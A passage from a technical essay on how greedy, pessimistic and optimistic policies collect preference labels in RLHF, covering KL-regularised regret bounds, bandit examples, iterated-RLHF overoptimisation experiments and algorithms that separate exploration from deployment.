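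For a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed for a loss of at most ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, instead of the usual 1/ε². The data need to cover only pairs of responses from the reference policy, because no other candidate policy can be far from it.

### The size of the constant

The main theorem in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives the constant as exp(1/β), but the proof gives exp(2/β)/β, which matches the formula above. The table shows both. The last column shows how much reward the best KL-regularised policy loses on average compared with always choosing response B from the first section. It assumes that the true rewards of responses A, B and C are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55.

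| β | exp(1/β) | exp(2/β)/β | Average reward lost by the regularised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 4.9 × 10⁹ | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 7.2 × 10⁸⁸ | 0.000005 |

No policy in this class can lose more than 2 per round on the regularised objective, so at β = 0.1 the bound gives no information until people have provided billions of labels. The other constants still matter at β = 1, where the full formula of Wang and colleagues limits average regret to 0.37 per round after a million labels, with five candidate reward functions and a 5% chance of failure. The offline bound for comparisons needs about 120,000 comparisons to guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 at β = 1, and 78 trillion at β = 0.1, with 1,000 candidate functions, the same chance of failure and perfect coverage.

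The KL penalty's effect depends on the size of β relative to the range of the rewards. If a reward model's scores span 10 points, a coefficient of 0.1 has the same effect as 0.01 would if the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

These are upper bounds, so actual losses may be much smaller. It is an open question whether the exponential factor is necessary for greedy learning when one response in each comparison comes from the reference policy. When both responses come from the current policy, the lower bound for online DPO in the previous section shows that some exponential delay is real.

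In simulations, greedy learning does well under a strong penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reports that greedy learning had slightly higher regret than two optimistic versions in five runs with six possible responses and β = 1. Wang and colleagues varied β from 2 down to 0.0005 in a problem with three prompts, three responses and 5,000 rounds. Greedy learning had much lower regret than an optimistic rule when β was large or moderate, but higher regret when β was very small. Both problems are far smaller than language generation.

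### How the corrections avoid the exponential factor

In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) show what pessimism adds to a KL penalty. The difficulty is that the intermediate policy in the first step of the proof may favour responses with few labels. If every error is an underestimate, moving from the true reward towards the estimate shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is then highest under the best policy, so the labels only have to cover that policy.

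Optimism has the opposite effect. If every error is an overestimate, probability moves towards the responses with the largest errors, and the average squared error is highest under the policy that the algorithm uses, whose responses people label next. Greedy estimates contain errors in both directions, so neither argument applies, and the factor exp(2/β) covers the worst case.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for K separate options, an optimistic rule's regret is at most about (K/β) × log²T, with no exponential factor. This is close to the best possible, since every method has regret of order (K/β) × log T on some problems. Both results require β above about √(K/T), which is 0.03 for 10 options and 10,000 rounds. Below that value the penalty hardly matters, and regret grows in proportion to √(KT), as in ordinary bandit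 problems.

For a fixed dataset sampled from the reference policy, Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of labels any method needs is, in the worst case, proportional to C*, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best regularised policy to its probability under the reference policy. C* is at most exp(1/β), but it reaches exp(1/(4β)) in their hard examples, so pessimism cannot always avoid needing exponentially many labels. Pessimism needs fewer labels when the reference policy already gives good responses often, because C* is then small, while the greedy bound still contains the same exponential factor as before.

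The fast offline rate also begins only when the number of labels, n, exceeds roughly the number of prompts times the number of responses times C*/β², according to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026). With one prompt, 10 responses and C* = 5, this threshold is about 5,000 labels at β = 0.1 and 500,000 at β = 0.01. With fewer labels, the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

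### Learning the regularised policy or the best response

All of these results measure regret against the best KL-regularised policy, which is random by design. Ji and colleagues point out that logarithmic regret on this measure does not imply low regret in the ordinary sense. In the example with A, B and C, a policy with no regularised regret at β = 1 still gets 0.079 less reward per round than always giving B, or about 790 less over 10,000 rounds.

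*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proposes a different measure, temperature-zero regret. It is the reward lost by picking the response that the fitted reward function ranks highest instead of the truly best one. The policy still samples responses randomly under the KL penalty to collect labels, but these responses do not count towards the regret. Once the fitted function ranks B first, the temperature-zero regret is zero, even if the estimated rewards of A and C are still inaccurate.

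Kang proves that greedy learning's total online regret on this measure stays below a fixed constant, however many rounds there are. With a fixed dataset from the reference policy, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reducing it to ε takes only about log(1/ε) comparisons. The key assumption is that the best response beats every alternative by at least some fixed margin. The learner can then rank a wrong response first only if it chooses a reward function that differs substantially from the true one. The probability that the data favour such a function falls exponentially as data accumulate, so its sum over all rounds is finite.

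The assumption is very restrictive because the margin has to hold for every candidate reward function, not just the true one. In a linear model or a neural network, the weights can change gradually from values that rank response A first to values that rank response B first, and somewhere in between A must tie with another response. Such a model can satisfy the assumption only if all its candidates agree on the best response. The theorem therefore applies mainly to finite lists of clearly different reward functions.

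The constant in the online bound also grows exponentially as β falls. For pairwise comparisons with average-zero rewards between −1 and 1, it includes the factor exp(8/β), which is about 3,000 at β = 1. The offline bound has no such factor, but few comparisons provide information about rare responses. If two candidate reward functions differ only on a response that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 attempts, only about one comparison in 500 helps distinguish them.

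Kang's simulation suggests that the result may hold in cases the proof doesn't cover. With six possible responses and β between 1/3 and 1, temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero within 100 rounds. Kang selected a problem with a clear best response, so the true reward function had a margin of at least 0.27, but the fitted model also allowed ties. Nobody can search all of a language model's possible responses for the highest-scoring one, so temperature-zero regret is most suitable when a reward model ranks a short list.

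### When no candidate reward function is correct

The theorems also assume that the true reward function is one of the candidates. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* that existing guarantees for KL-regularised learning do not cover models too simple to represent the true reward. They measure the mismatch as the best candidate's largest error on any prompt and response.

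More labels cannot remove this error. If the estimate is off by 0.1 on every response, the first step of the greedy proof allows a loss of up to 0.1²/β in every round, which is 0.1 at β = 0.1. Regret can then grow in proportion to T instead of log T. Hong and colleagues prove guarantees for optimistic algorithms that add the size of the mismatch to their bonuses, but the main results require knowing that size in advance. An ordinary σ does not measure the mismatch, just as it does not measure errors that all members of an ensemble share.

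### Replacing the KL penalty

The KL divergence belongs to the family of f-divergences, which average f(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses for some convex function f. The KL divergence uses f(x) = x log x, and the χ² divergence uses a multiple of (x − 1)².

Zhao and colleagues give the strongest argument for greedy learning from a fixed dataset. If f curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate, as it does for χ², the number of labels the plain estimate needs is proportional to 1/(βε), with no exponential factor, and the data need not cover the best policy well. The loss is at most a multiple of the squared error under the reference policy, which is also the source of the labels. In their simulations, coverage affected the loss under a KL penalty but made almost no difference under a χ² penalty.

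The drawback is that the target policy makes less use of rare responses with high rewards. Suppose one response has a reference probability of 0.1% and a reward 0.5 higher than all the others, and β is 0.1. The best KL-regularised policy gives that response 13% of the time. With f(x) = (x − 1)²/2, the best policy gives it only 0.6% of the time. Greedy learning is accurate here partly because the penalty keeps the policy from using a rare response often.

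*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves logarithmic regret for an optimistic online learning algorithm under a range of divergences. Compared with the bound for KL alone, the bound is tighter for a mixture of χ² and KL and looser for forward KL. The paper has no theorem for greedy learning, but its second algorithm helps explain why greedy learning works.

That algorithm starts from a sampling distribution that favours responses whose probability in the policy would change the most if their estimated reward changed slightly. Under a KL penalty, the probability is an exponential function of the reward, and the derivative of an exponential is proportional to the exponential, so this distribution is exactly the greedy policy. The algorithm draws both responses from it in at most about half of the rounds. In the other rounds, it guards against poor early estimates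 by shifting the distribution towards high estimated rewards for one response and towards low ones for the other. In simulations with ten responses, this algorithm did best, and greedy learning was competitive.

### Strong or weak penalty, good or poor reference

The next table shows how the penalty and the reference policy together affect greedy learning. One response is 0.5 better than all the others. The third column gives its probability in the best KL-regularised policy, and the fourth gives its probability when the estimate mistakenly puts it 0.5 below the others.

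| Reference probability of the best response | β | Under the true reward | Under the mistaken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 99.99% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 96% | 1 in 22 million |

Greedy learning is sensible when the reference policy is good and the KL penalty is strong. The learned policy then gives the best response often enough for labels to correct a mistake in its predicted reward, so a bonus or penalty for uncertainty would add little.

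When the reference policy is good and the KL penalty is weak, the current policy almost stops producing the best response. Drawing one response in each comparison from the reference policy solves much of this problem, because the best response then appears in at least 30% of comparisons. The exploration then comes from sampling the reference policy, and the KL penalty contributes very little.

If the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty makes learning easy but leaves almost no room for improvement, since even the ideal policy under that penalty gives the best response only 0.2% of the time. A weak penalty allows a much better policy, but greedy learning may take a very long time to find it. If one response in each comparison is drawn from the reference policy, the best response appears that way about once in 1,000 comparisons. Optimism can help most here if people continue to label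 new responses. In a fixed set of 1,000 comparisons from the reference policy, the best response appears about twice, which is too little evidence for any method to identify it reliably. Pessimism still limits the harm from overrating other rare responses in that case.

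## Why pessimistic policies collect uninformative labels

A pessimistic policy mostly gives responses that people have already labelled many times. If people then label the policy's responses, most of the new labels are for responses that the predictor already scores accurately, and its errors on other responses remain. Guarantees for a fixed set of labels do not cover this problem, because it builds up over repeated rounds.

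### Three responses over many rounds

Responses A, B and C from the first section have means of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, and σ values of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45. With k = 1, the pessimistic rule picks A. Suppose people score the chosen response once per round, the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the scores for A average 0.60. The lower bounds then change as follows.

| Labels added to A | σ of A | Lower bound of A | Lower bound of B | Lower bound of C |
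|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.550 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.556 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.574 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.591 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A's lead over B nearly doubles, although nobody has learned anything about B. A new label is as likely to raise the mean as to lower it, but it always reduces σ, so on average it raises the labeled response's lower bound.

The pessimistic policy could still switch from A to B if ten labels for A averaged below 0.34, because A's lower bound would then fall below B's. If A's true reward is 0.60, this happens less than 1% of the time.

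The next table gives σ after 100 rounds under each rule, assuming that the true rewards of A and B equal their means and that every label matches the true reward.

| Rule | True reward of C | σ of A | σ of B | σ of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | either | 0.026 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Greedy | either | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.45 |
| Optimism | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.25 |
| Optimism | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.030 |

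The pessimistic policy uses 100 labels to reduce A's σ by 0.024, whereas a single label on C would have reduced C's σ by 0.20. The greedy policy collects information about B, and it would have gone back to A if B had turned out worse.

So a pessimistic policy can discover that the response it uses is worse than predicted, but not that a response it avoids is better.

### Regret that grows in every round

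Sentenac and colleagues analyze long-run regret in a bandit problem with K options. Option i starts with nᵢ labels, with N labels across all options, and each of T further rounds adds one label to the chosen option. The table gives the worst-case total regret against the best option, ignoring constants and logarithms. As before, n_min is the smallest nᵢ.

| Rounds | Lower-bound rule | Upper-bound rule |
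|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1/√n_min | 1/√n_min |
| T = N | N/√n_min | √(KN) |
| T much larger than N | T/√n_min | √(KT) |

With one round, the two rules are equally good by this measure, as Xiao and colleagues also found. Over more rounds, the lower-bound rule can keep losing the same amount each round, while the upper-bound rule's average loss shrinks. Suppose there are 10 options, with 9,100 labels on one and 100 on each of the others. Either rule can lose about 0.1 in a single round. Over a million rounds, the lower-bound rule can lose about 100,000 in total, or 0.1 per round, while the upper-bound rule can lose about 3,200, or 0.003 per round.

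The proof of linear growth uses a problem in which option 1 has the fewest initial labels, n_min. Its true reward is 0.5 + 1/√n_min, and its labels have noise with a standard deviation of 1. Option 2 always gives exactly 0.5, and all the others give 0. The average of option 1's initial labels has a standard deviation of 1/√n_min, so it falls below 0.5 about 16% of the time. When it does, option 2 has both the higher average and the narrower interval, so the lower-bound rule picks it. New labels on option 2 only confirm its value, so the policy never labels option 1 again. It then loses 1/√n_min in every round, so the expected total loss over T rounds is at least 0.15T/√n_min.

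A probability of 16% is enough for the proof, but the actual probability can be much higher. Suppose option 1 has 100 labels, option 2 has 9,100 and k is 2. The lower-bound rule starts with option 2 whenever option 1's average is below 0.68. This happens 79% of the time, because option 1's true reward is only 0.60. The greedy rule gets stuck on option 2 about 30% of the time, either at the start or after unlucky later labels. The upper-bound rule gets stuck on it less than 1% of the time.

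Sentenac and colleagues define each lower bound as the highest value it has had so far. This is valid because a value that was once below the true reward stays below it. But the chosen option's lower bound can then never fall, so the rule repeats its first choice in every round, whatever the new labels are.

The simulations had 20 options. Ten had 200 labels each and a true reward of 0.5, and the other ten had no labels. In one version, nine of the unlabelled options had a true reward of 0.25 and the tenth had 0.75. The lower-bound rule never tried an unlabelled option, so it lost 0.25 per round relative to the best option, or 50 after 200 rounds and 500 after 2,000. The upper-bound rule lost more than 50 over 200 rounds, because it was still trying the poor options, but much less than 500 over 2,000. In the other version, all the unlabelled options had a true reward of 0.25, so the lower-bound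 rule lost nothing and exploration only reduced the reward.

They also ran a test on advertising data that shows how a policy's own choices can make its labels less informative. They trained a model to predict clicks on a random sample of 30,000 ads, minus a tenth held back for testing. They then simulated deployment over 30,000 rounds. In each round the model chose the ad it rated most likely to be clicked out of ten, and the outcome became a new label. Six models trained on these new labels had prediction losses between 0.64 and 1.06 on the held-back random ads, against 0.39 for the original model. Predicting a 50% chance for every ad would give a loss of 0.69. The deployed model was greedy rather than pessimistic, and part of the gap probably arises because people click on the selected ads more often than on random ones. But the labels from selected ads were far less useful for judging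 ads in general, even though the two sets were the same size.

The researchers then treated each prediction model as an option in a bandit problem. When one of the new models was better than the deployed one, the lower-bound rule got more clicks over 3,000 rounds, and the upper-bound rule got more over 300,000. When the deployed model was the best available, the lower-bound rule got more clicks over both lengths, but by a smaller margin over the longer one. The next section describes their algorithm for switching between the two rules.

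Greedy and pessimistic choices fail in much the same way when all options start with the same number of labels. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who read all earlier ratings and then choose one of two products, each of which starts with N₀ ratings. If the products differ in quality by at most about 1/√N₀, the probability that no customer ever buys the better one is at least of order 1/√N₀. This holds whether customers are greedy and go by the average rating or are pessimistic to any degree, even if the degree varies between customers.

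Banihashem and colleagues prove that an optimistic population with a fixed confidence multiplier k also has some fixed chance of permanently abandoning the better product. In the example with C, suppose C's true reward is 0.95. With k = 1, if C's first label is below 0.41, which has a probability of 3.5%, its upper bound is below 0.70 and the policy settles on B. With k = 2, the first label would have to be below 0.05, which has a probability of about 0.1%. The chance falls exponentially with the square of k, so k needs to grow only slowly with the number of rounds.

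### How much one comparison can teach

In RLHF the labels are usually comparisons, and a comparison reduces uncertainty only about a difference in reward. Let d be the reward of the first response minus that of the second, s the standard deviation of d that comes from missing labels, and p the probability that the labeller picks the first response. The value of the label follows in four steps:

1. If d rises by a small amount, p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount, which is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve.
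2. An uncertainty of s about d therefore causes an uncertainty of about p(1 − p)s about p. Its square is the part of the label's variance that comes from missing labels.
3. Even if d were known exactly, the label would still have a variance of p(1 − p), which is noise.
4. Dividing the square from step 2 by the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio p(1 − p)s². The label reduces the variance of d from s² to about s²/(1 + p(1 − p)s²), and it provides about ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)s²) bits of information.

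A comparison is informative only if both factors are large. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for linear rewards, where the size and direction of the difference in features replace s. Zhou and Biyik point out that the first factor, p(1 − p), is largest when the two rewards are equal.

The second factor depends on both responses together. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) writes each comparison as a list of numbers with 1 for one response, −1 for the other and 0 for all the rest. Combining this list with the covariances of the reward estimates gives

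s² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2 × covariance,

so an error that affects both responses equally cancels out. The table applies the formula to A, B and C, assuming independent errors. A′ is a second familiar response with the same mean and σ as A.

| Pair | p(1 − p) | s² | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.0009 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.043 | 0.008 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.036 |
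| B and C | 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.042 |

Comparing A with C gives about 40 times as much information as comparing A with A′. The predicted result is close to 50–50 in every row, so the pairs look equally uncertain if we consider only the label. Labellers split evenly on two familiar responses because the responses are about equally good, and the predictor has already learned that. When a pessimistic policy generates both responses, most pairs are of this kind.

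Even the better comparisons give little information when rewards differ by so little. Near 50–50, one comparison gives about as much information as a direct score of d with a noise standard deviation of 2, so it takes about 59 comparisons of A with C to halve s. Careless labelling reduces the information further. In the model of *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), limited attention shrinks the influence of the reward difference on the labeller's choice, and the information falls with the square of that influence, so halving the influence means people have to make four times as many comparisons.

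### Random sampling rescues B but not C

A KL-regularised policy samples its responses, so it doesn't always give the most likely one. With β = 0.1 and the effective reward μ − σ²/(2β), the pessimistic policy from the earlier example gives A 71% of the time and B 29%. B appears often enough for labels to correct the mistake about it. Suppose people score 100 draws, of which 29 are B, and the scores average 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B. B's σ falls from 0.20 to 0.05, most of its penalty disappears, and its share of the policy rises to about 71%.

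C appears only about once in 50,000 draws. Labels on A and B make C even rarer because they remove the penalties on A and B. Once people know the rewards of A and B almost exactly, C appears about once in 150,000 draws. Yet a single score of 0.95 for C at the start would have raised its share of draws to 26%.

When people compare responses, C also has to be paired with a different response. The table shows how many comparisons they would have to make, on average, to get 59 such pairs. It assumes that the policy stays fixed and that the reference policy gives each response a third of the time.

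| Reward behind the policy | C's share of draws | Both responses from the policy | One from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ (greedy) | 14% | 245 | 155 |
| μ − σ | 0.7% | 4,300 | 176 |
| μ − σ²/(2β) | 0.002% | 1.5 million | 177 |
| μ + σ²/(2β) | 99.9% | 21,000 | 89 |

When both responses come from the current policy, the greedy policy learns about C fastest. The optimistic policy is slow for a different reason than the pessimistic policy. It nearly always compares C with itself. Drawing one response from the reference policy solves both problems here, but only because this reference policy gives C often. If it gave C once in 10,000 responses, the pessimistic policy would still need more than half a million comparisons.

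### Four rounds of RLHF

Experiments with language models have mostly tested whether repeated labelling reduces overoptimisation, not which policy collects the best labels. The most detailed is in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), who ran four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better one. They then trained a new reward model on the labels and used it to train the policy with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Nearly all results are averages over eight runs.

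Repeated labelling helped. The first-round policy's gold reward collapsed below zero once its KL divergence from the initial model passed about 200. When each round restarted from the initial model, fourth-round policies kept a positive gold reward past that point. The gap between predicted and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still overoptimised somewhat.

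Wolf and colleagues varied three things. The first was how they used labels from earlier rounds. Training the reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds gave the best results, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round, the pooled set had 4,000 comparisons and the newest set only 1,000. A fixed-size sample drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest labels alone, so most of the advantage probably came from the number of labels rather than their variety.

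They also tried combining the reward models of successive rounds. With 70 million parameters, neither the mean of the models nor their lowest prediction matched pooling the labels. With 160 million, both improved more than the other methods and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Using the lowest prediction is pessimistic, so pessimism did not visibly stop progress within four rounds. But the mean has no penalty and improved in the same way, so the improvement is not evidence for pessimism.

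Four rounds may be too few to reveal a drawback of this kind of ensemble. Each round adds a model and keeps the old ones, so the lowest prediction for a response can fall but never rise. If the first reward model greatly underrates C, later labels can correct the later models, but the minimum will stay at least as low as the first model's prediction.

The third choice was where to start each round's policy training. Restarting from the initial model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round's result often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from weights partway between the previous round's starting point and its result gave steady improvement, but remained worse than full restarts and could not fix the worst runs. Restarting also matters for the labels because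 a policy that has lost most of its randomness writes two similar responses to each prompt, and comparing them provides little information.

The study measured the reward of the policies and how closely predicted rewards matched gold rewards, but not how informative the labels were. No experiment on language models seems to have directly measured whether pessimistic policies collect worse labels. A direct test would collect the same number of comparisons with a pessimistic, a greedy and an optimistic policy, train the same reward model on each set, and compare the errors on a common set of responses. Until someone does this, the argument rests on bandit theory and the formula for the information in a comparison.

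### When exploiting an error corrects it

A policy that exploits the reward predictor's errors can also produce the labels that correct them. For example, the neatly formatted response D from an earlier section has a predicted reward of 0.80 but a true reward of 0.30. A greedy policy gives D often, so people label it and its predicted reward falls. This exposes overrated responses more thoroughly than random sampling would, so some overoptimisation is useful over repeated rounds. A pessimistic policy that avoids an overrated response is protected from the error while the penalty lasts, but the error stays in the predictor, and a later policy with a weaker penalty may exploit it.

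This kind of correction fixes only overestimates, because the greedy policy favours responses that the predictor overrates, so those get labelled while underrated responses stay unlabelled. The correction does not depend on σ, so it can correct errors that all members of an ensemble share, which an uncertainty penalty cannot prevent.

The correction can fail if the predictor is too simple. Suppose short answers are worth 0, medium ones 1 and long ones 0, and the predictor can only fit a straight line to length. After training on short and medium answers, it predicts a reward of 2 for long ones. The policy then writes long answers, and people score them 0. If the predictor now trains on only the medium and long answers, it predicts 2 for short ones. If it trains on all three, it predicts ⅓ for every length. More labels can't remove the error, because no straight line fits all three rewards.

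Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can even reinforce the errors that a policy exploits. They derive a correction for the effect of each response on the next reward model. In a simplified form, it adds to the predicted reward

−(predicted reward − true reward) × (sensitivity of the prediction to retraining)².

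The correction lowers the predicted rewards of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones, whereas pessimism lowers all uncertain rewards and optimism raises them all. The true reward is unknown in practice, so one version of the method estimates the error from the latest change in the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a response's predicted reward, this version lowers it further.

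In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, the ordinary policy first moved towards the best behaviour and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. The drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward. The network also trained on only the latest 50 labels, with five new ones added each round, so each label dropped out after ten rounds. Pooling old labels, as Wolf and colleagues did, might prevent some of the drift.

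Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model for 500 rounds, updating only the last layer of the reward model. On 817 test questions, a judge preferred the corrected policy 440 times and the ordinary policy 256 times, with 121 ties. This corrected policy asked the simulated labeller about every candidate response, so it had information that the ordinary policy lacked. A version without that extra information won 242 comparisons against the ordinary policy and lost 201, with 374 ties. The experiments did not include an uncertainty penalty, so they don't show whether a pessimistic policy would avoid the collapse.

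## Separating the policy that gathers labels from the policy that is used

Optimism and pessimism conflict sharply only when users receive the same responses that people label. If only paid annotators read a response, a bad one wastes a label but does no other harm. One policy can then explore to gather labels while another, trained on those labels, responds to users.

In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish two situations. A company that learns from its users' choices has to keep both responses in every comparison good, while one that pays annotators only wants the best final policy for the fewest labels.

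Their methods use Thompson sampling, a randomised alternative to the upper bound. It draws one reward function at random from those that fit the labels and picks the best response under that function. If the uncertainty about responses A, B and C from the first section follows bell curves, Thompson sampling picks A about a sixth of the time, B about half and C about a third.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a pair to label:

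- pick both responses by Thompson sampling;
- pick one by Thompson sampling, and pair it with the response that makes the outcome of the comparison most uncertain;
- pick the pair with the most uncertain difference in reward, regardless of quality.

During labelling, choosing both responses by Thompson sampling gave the best responses, and choosing the most uncertain pair gave the worst. The final policy learned fastest under the mixed rule and slowest when both responses came from Thompson sampling. A reward model provided the labels, but the reason for the change in ranking does not depend on that. Two responses that are both probably good are pleasant for users, but comparing them gives the predictor little information.

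### A budget for exploration

When a single policy has to do both jobs, it can still explore at some times and play safe at others. The algorithm of Sentenac and colleagues, called OTO (offline-to-online), decides this round by round in a bandit problem with K options. It needs three quantities:

- L₀ is the highest lower bound at the start.
- W is twice the average width of the policy that collected the original data, or √(2 log(K/δ)) × Σ√nᵢ/N, where δ sets the chance that the bounds fail.
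- The benchmark is L₀ − αW, where a larger α permits more exploration.

In each round OTO computes a budget by adding up three parts:

1. for every earlier exploratory choice, the chosen option's current lower bound minus the benchmark;
2. the same difference for the option that now has the highest upper bound;
3. αW for every earlier safe choice and for every round still to come.

If the budget is positive, OTO plays the option with the highest upper bound. Otherwise it plays the one with the highest lower bound. The third part of the budget comes from safe choices. A safe choice is worth at least L₀, which is αW above the benchmark, and OTO counts this margin for future rounds in advance because it could play safe in all of them.

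Suppose the old policy gave A 93% of the time, B 6% and C 1%. With k = 1, W is about 0.13. With α = 0.5, αW is about 0.06 and the benchmark is 0.55 − 0.06 = 0.49. In the next table, we assume that a label for C is 0.20 and labels for B are 0.70.

| Total rounds | Round | Highest upper bound | Budget | OTO plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | C | (0.10 − 0.49) + 4 × 0.06 = −0.15 | A |
| 5 | 2 | C | −0.15 | A |
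| 20 | 1 | C | (0.10 − 0.49) + 19 × 0.06 = 0.75 | C |
| 20 | 2 | B | −0.39 + 0.01 + 18 × 0.06 = 0.70 | B |
| 20 | 3 | B | −0.39 + 2 × 0.04 + 17 × 0.06 = 0.72 | B |

With five rounds, one trial of C could lose more reward than the remaining rounds can make up for. Playing A leaves the budget unchanged, so OTO plays A every time. With 20 rounds, there is enough time to make up for that loss, so OTO tries C, which turns out to be poor, and then plays B from then on.

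The first guarantee limits how far OTO can fall below the old policy. As long as the bounds hold, OTO's total reward over T rounds is at least T times the benchmark, because it explores only when its surplus over the benchmark is large enough to offset the worst plausible shortfall. The benchmark is at most (1 + α)W below the old policy's average reward, so OTO's average reward per round is also at most (1 + α)W below it. The pure lower-bound rule has the same guarantee with α = 0.

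The second guarantee concerns the best option. OTO's total regret has a bound of the same form as the upper-bound rule's, plus an extra term,

12K log(K/δ)/(αW) + K,

which does not grow with the number of rounds. For the earlier dataset with 9,100 labels on one option and 100 on each of nine others, take α = 1 and a 2% chance of failure over a million rounds. The extra term is then about 21,000, or 0.02 per round. The loss against the old policy could be as large as 0.24 per round, which is a weak promise when average rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantees show that OTO combines the strengths of both rules, but their constants are too large to predict its actual losses.

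In simulations where the old policy was already the best, OTO explored at first, ran out of budget, and then played safe until the end. When an unlabelled option was better and there were 2,000 rounds, it explored throughout and did as well as the upper-bound rule. On the advertising data, α = 0.3 and α = 1 both performed nearly as well as the better of the two pure rules.

If the number of rounds is unknown, OTO starts with a horizon of two rounds and doubles it whenever it runs out. Each doubling adds savings, which starts a short burst of exploration. Doubling the horizon slightly weakens the guarantee against the old policy, to (1 + 2α)W per round, and loses some reward when the upper-bound rule would have been right from the start.

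### Exploring with one policy and deploying another

OTO needs a budget because each exploratory choice counts towards its reward. *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (Sobol Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes that restriction for simulated robots. An optimistic policy explores with a bonus for unfamiliar states until the interaction budget is used up. A second policy, the only one put into use, then trains from scratch on all the recorded data with a pessimistic method and no bonus.

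In theory the bonus fades as states become familiar, so the exploring policy should eventually become good by itself. In the experiments, the bonus was still substantial when training ended, and the exploring policy kept visiting new places instead of finishing the task. Retraining removes this bias. On robot manipulation tasks, it improved average performance by 26% with one standard learning algorithm and by 14% with another. On two locomotion tasks with sparse rewards, the improvement was 165%. Training the second policy takes more computation but no further interaction.

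These robots received the true reward at every step, so the experiments test exploration of the environment, not of an uncertain reward predictor. The argument for pessimism in the second stage is the same in both cases, because no more data are collected at that stage.

Xiong and colleagues designed a two-policy scheme for comparisons. The main policy is greedy: it is the best KL-regularised policy for the mean reward estimate. The second policy writes the other response in each comparison, and the algorithm chooses it to maximise the width

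w = k√(gᵀH⁻¹g),

where g is the difference between the average features of the two policies' responses. There is one restriction: β times the KL divergence of the second policy from the main one may not exceed w. So the second policy may move further from the main policy only where the uncertainty is large enough to justify it.

The proof that this works has three steps:

1. The main policy's loss against the best policy is the prediction error on the difference between them, minus β times the KL divergence. A loss against the best policy cannot be negative, so the best policy satisfies the restriction.
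2. The main policy's loss is therefore at most the best policy's width, and the second policy's width is at least as large as that.
3. People compare the responses of exactly these two policies, so the labels shrink the width that limits the loss.

With d features, reaching a loss of ε requires on the order of d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, where γ is again the lowest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. The original data need no particular coverage. The guarantee applies only to the main policy. The second policy's responses can be much worse at first, but as labels accumulate, w shrinks and the restriction pulls the second policy towards the main one.

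In the example with A, B and C, the greedy policy at β = 0.1 gives C 14% of the time. A second policy that always gives C has a width of 0.41, and no other policy has a larger one. Its KL penalty is 0.20, so it satisfies the restriction. With one response from each policy, people would need about 69 comparisons to get 59 informative pairs with C, instead of 245 when both responses come from the greedy policy.

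For language models the width has no exact formula, so Xiong and colleagues used simpler substitutes. In one experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the second policy was the initial model. Offline DPO on 77,000 comparisons reached a gold reward of 2.15. Starting with 25,000 comparisons and collecting the other 52,000 during training raised it to 2.67. A method that collected no new labels and used its own reward model to score fresh responses reached 2.59, so most of the gain came from training on fresh responses. In a larger experiment, the second policy gave the best of eight responses from the main policy. That rule favours high predicted reward rather than uncertainty, so neither experiment tests the part of the scheme that maximises uncertainty.

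### Choosing which pair people compare

A simpler approach uses one policy to generate many responses to each prompt and a selection rule to pick two of them for labelling. As in SURE, uncertainty then affects which responses are labelled but not the reward that trains the policy.

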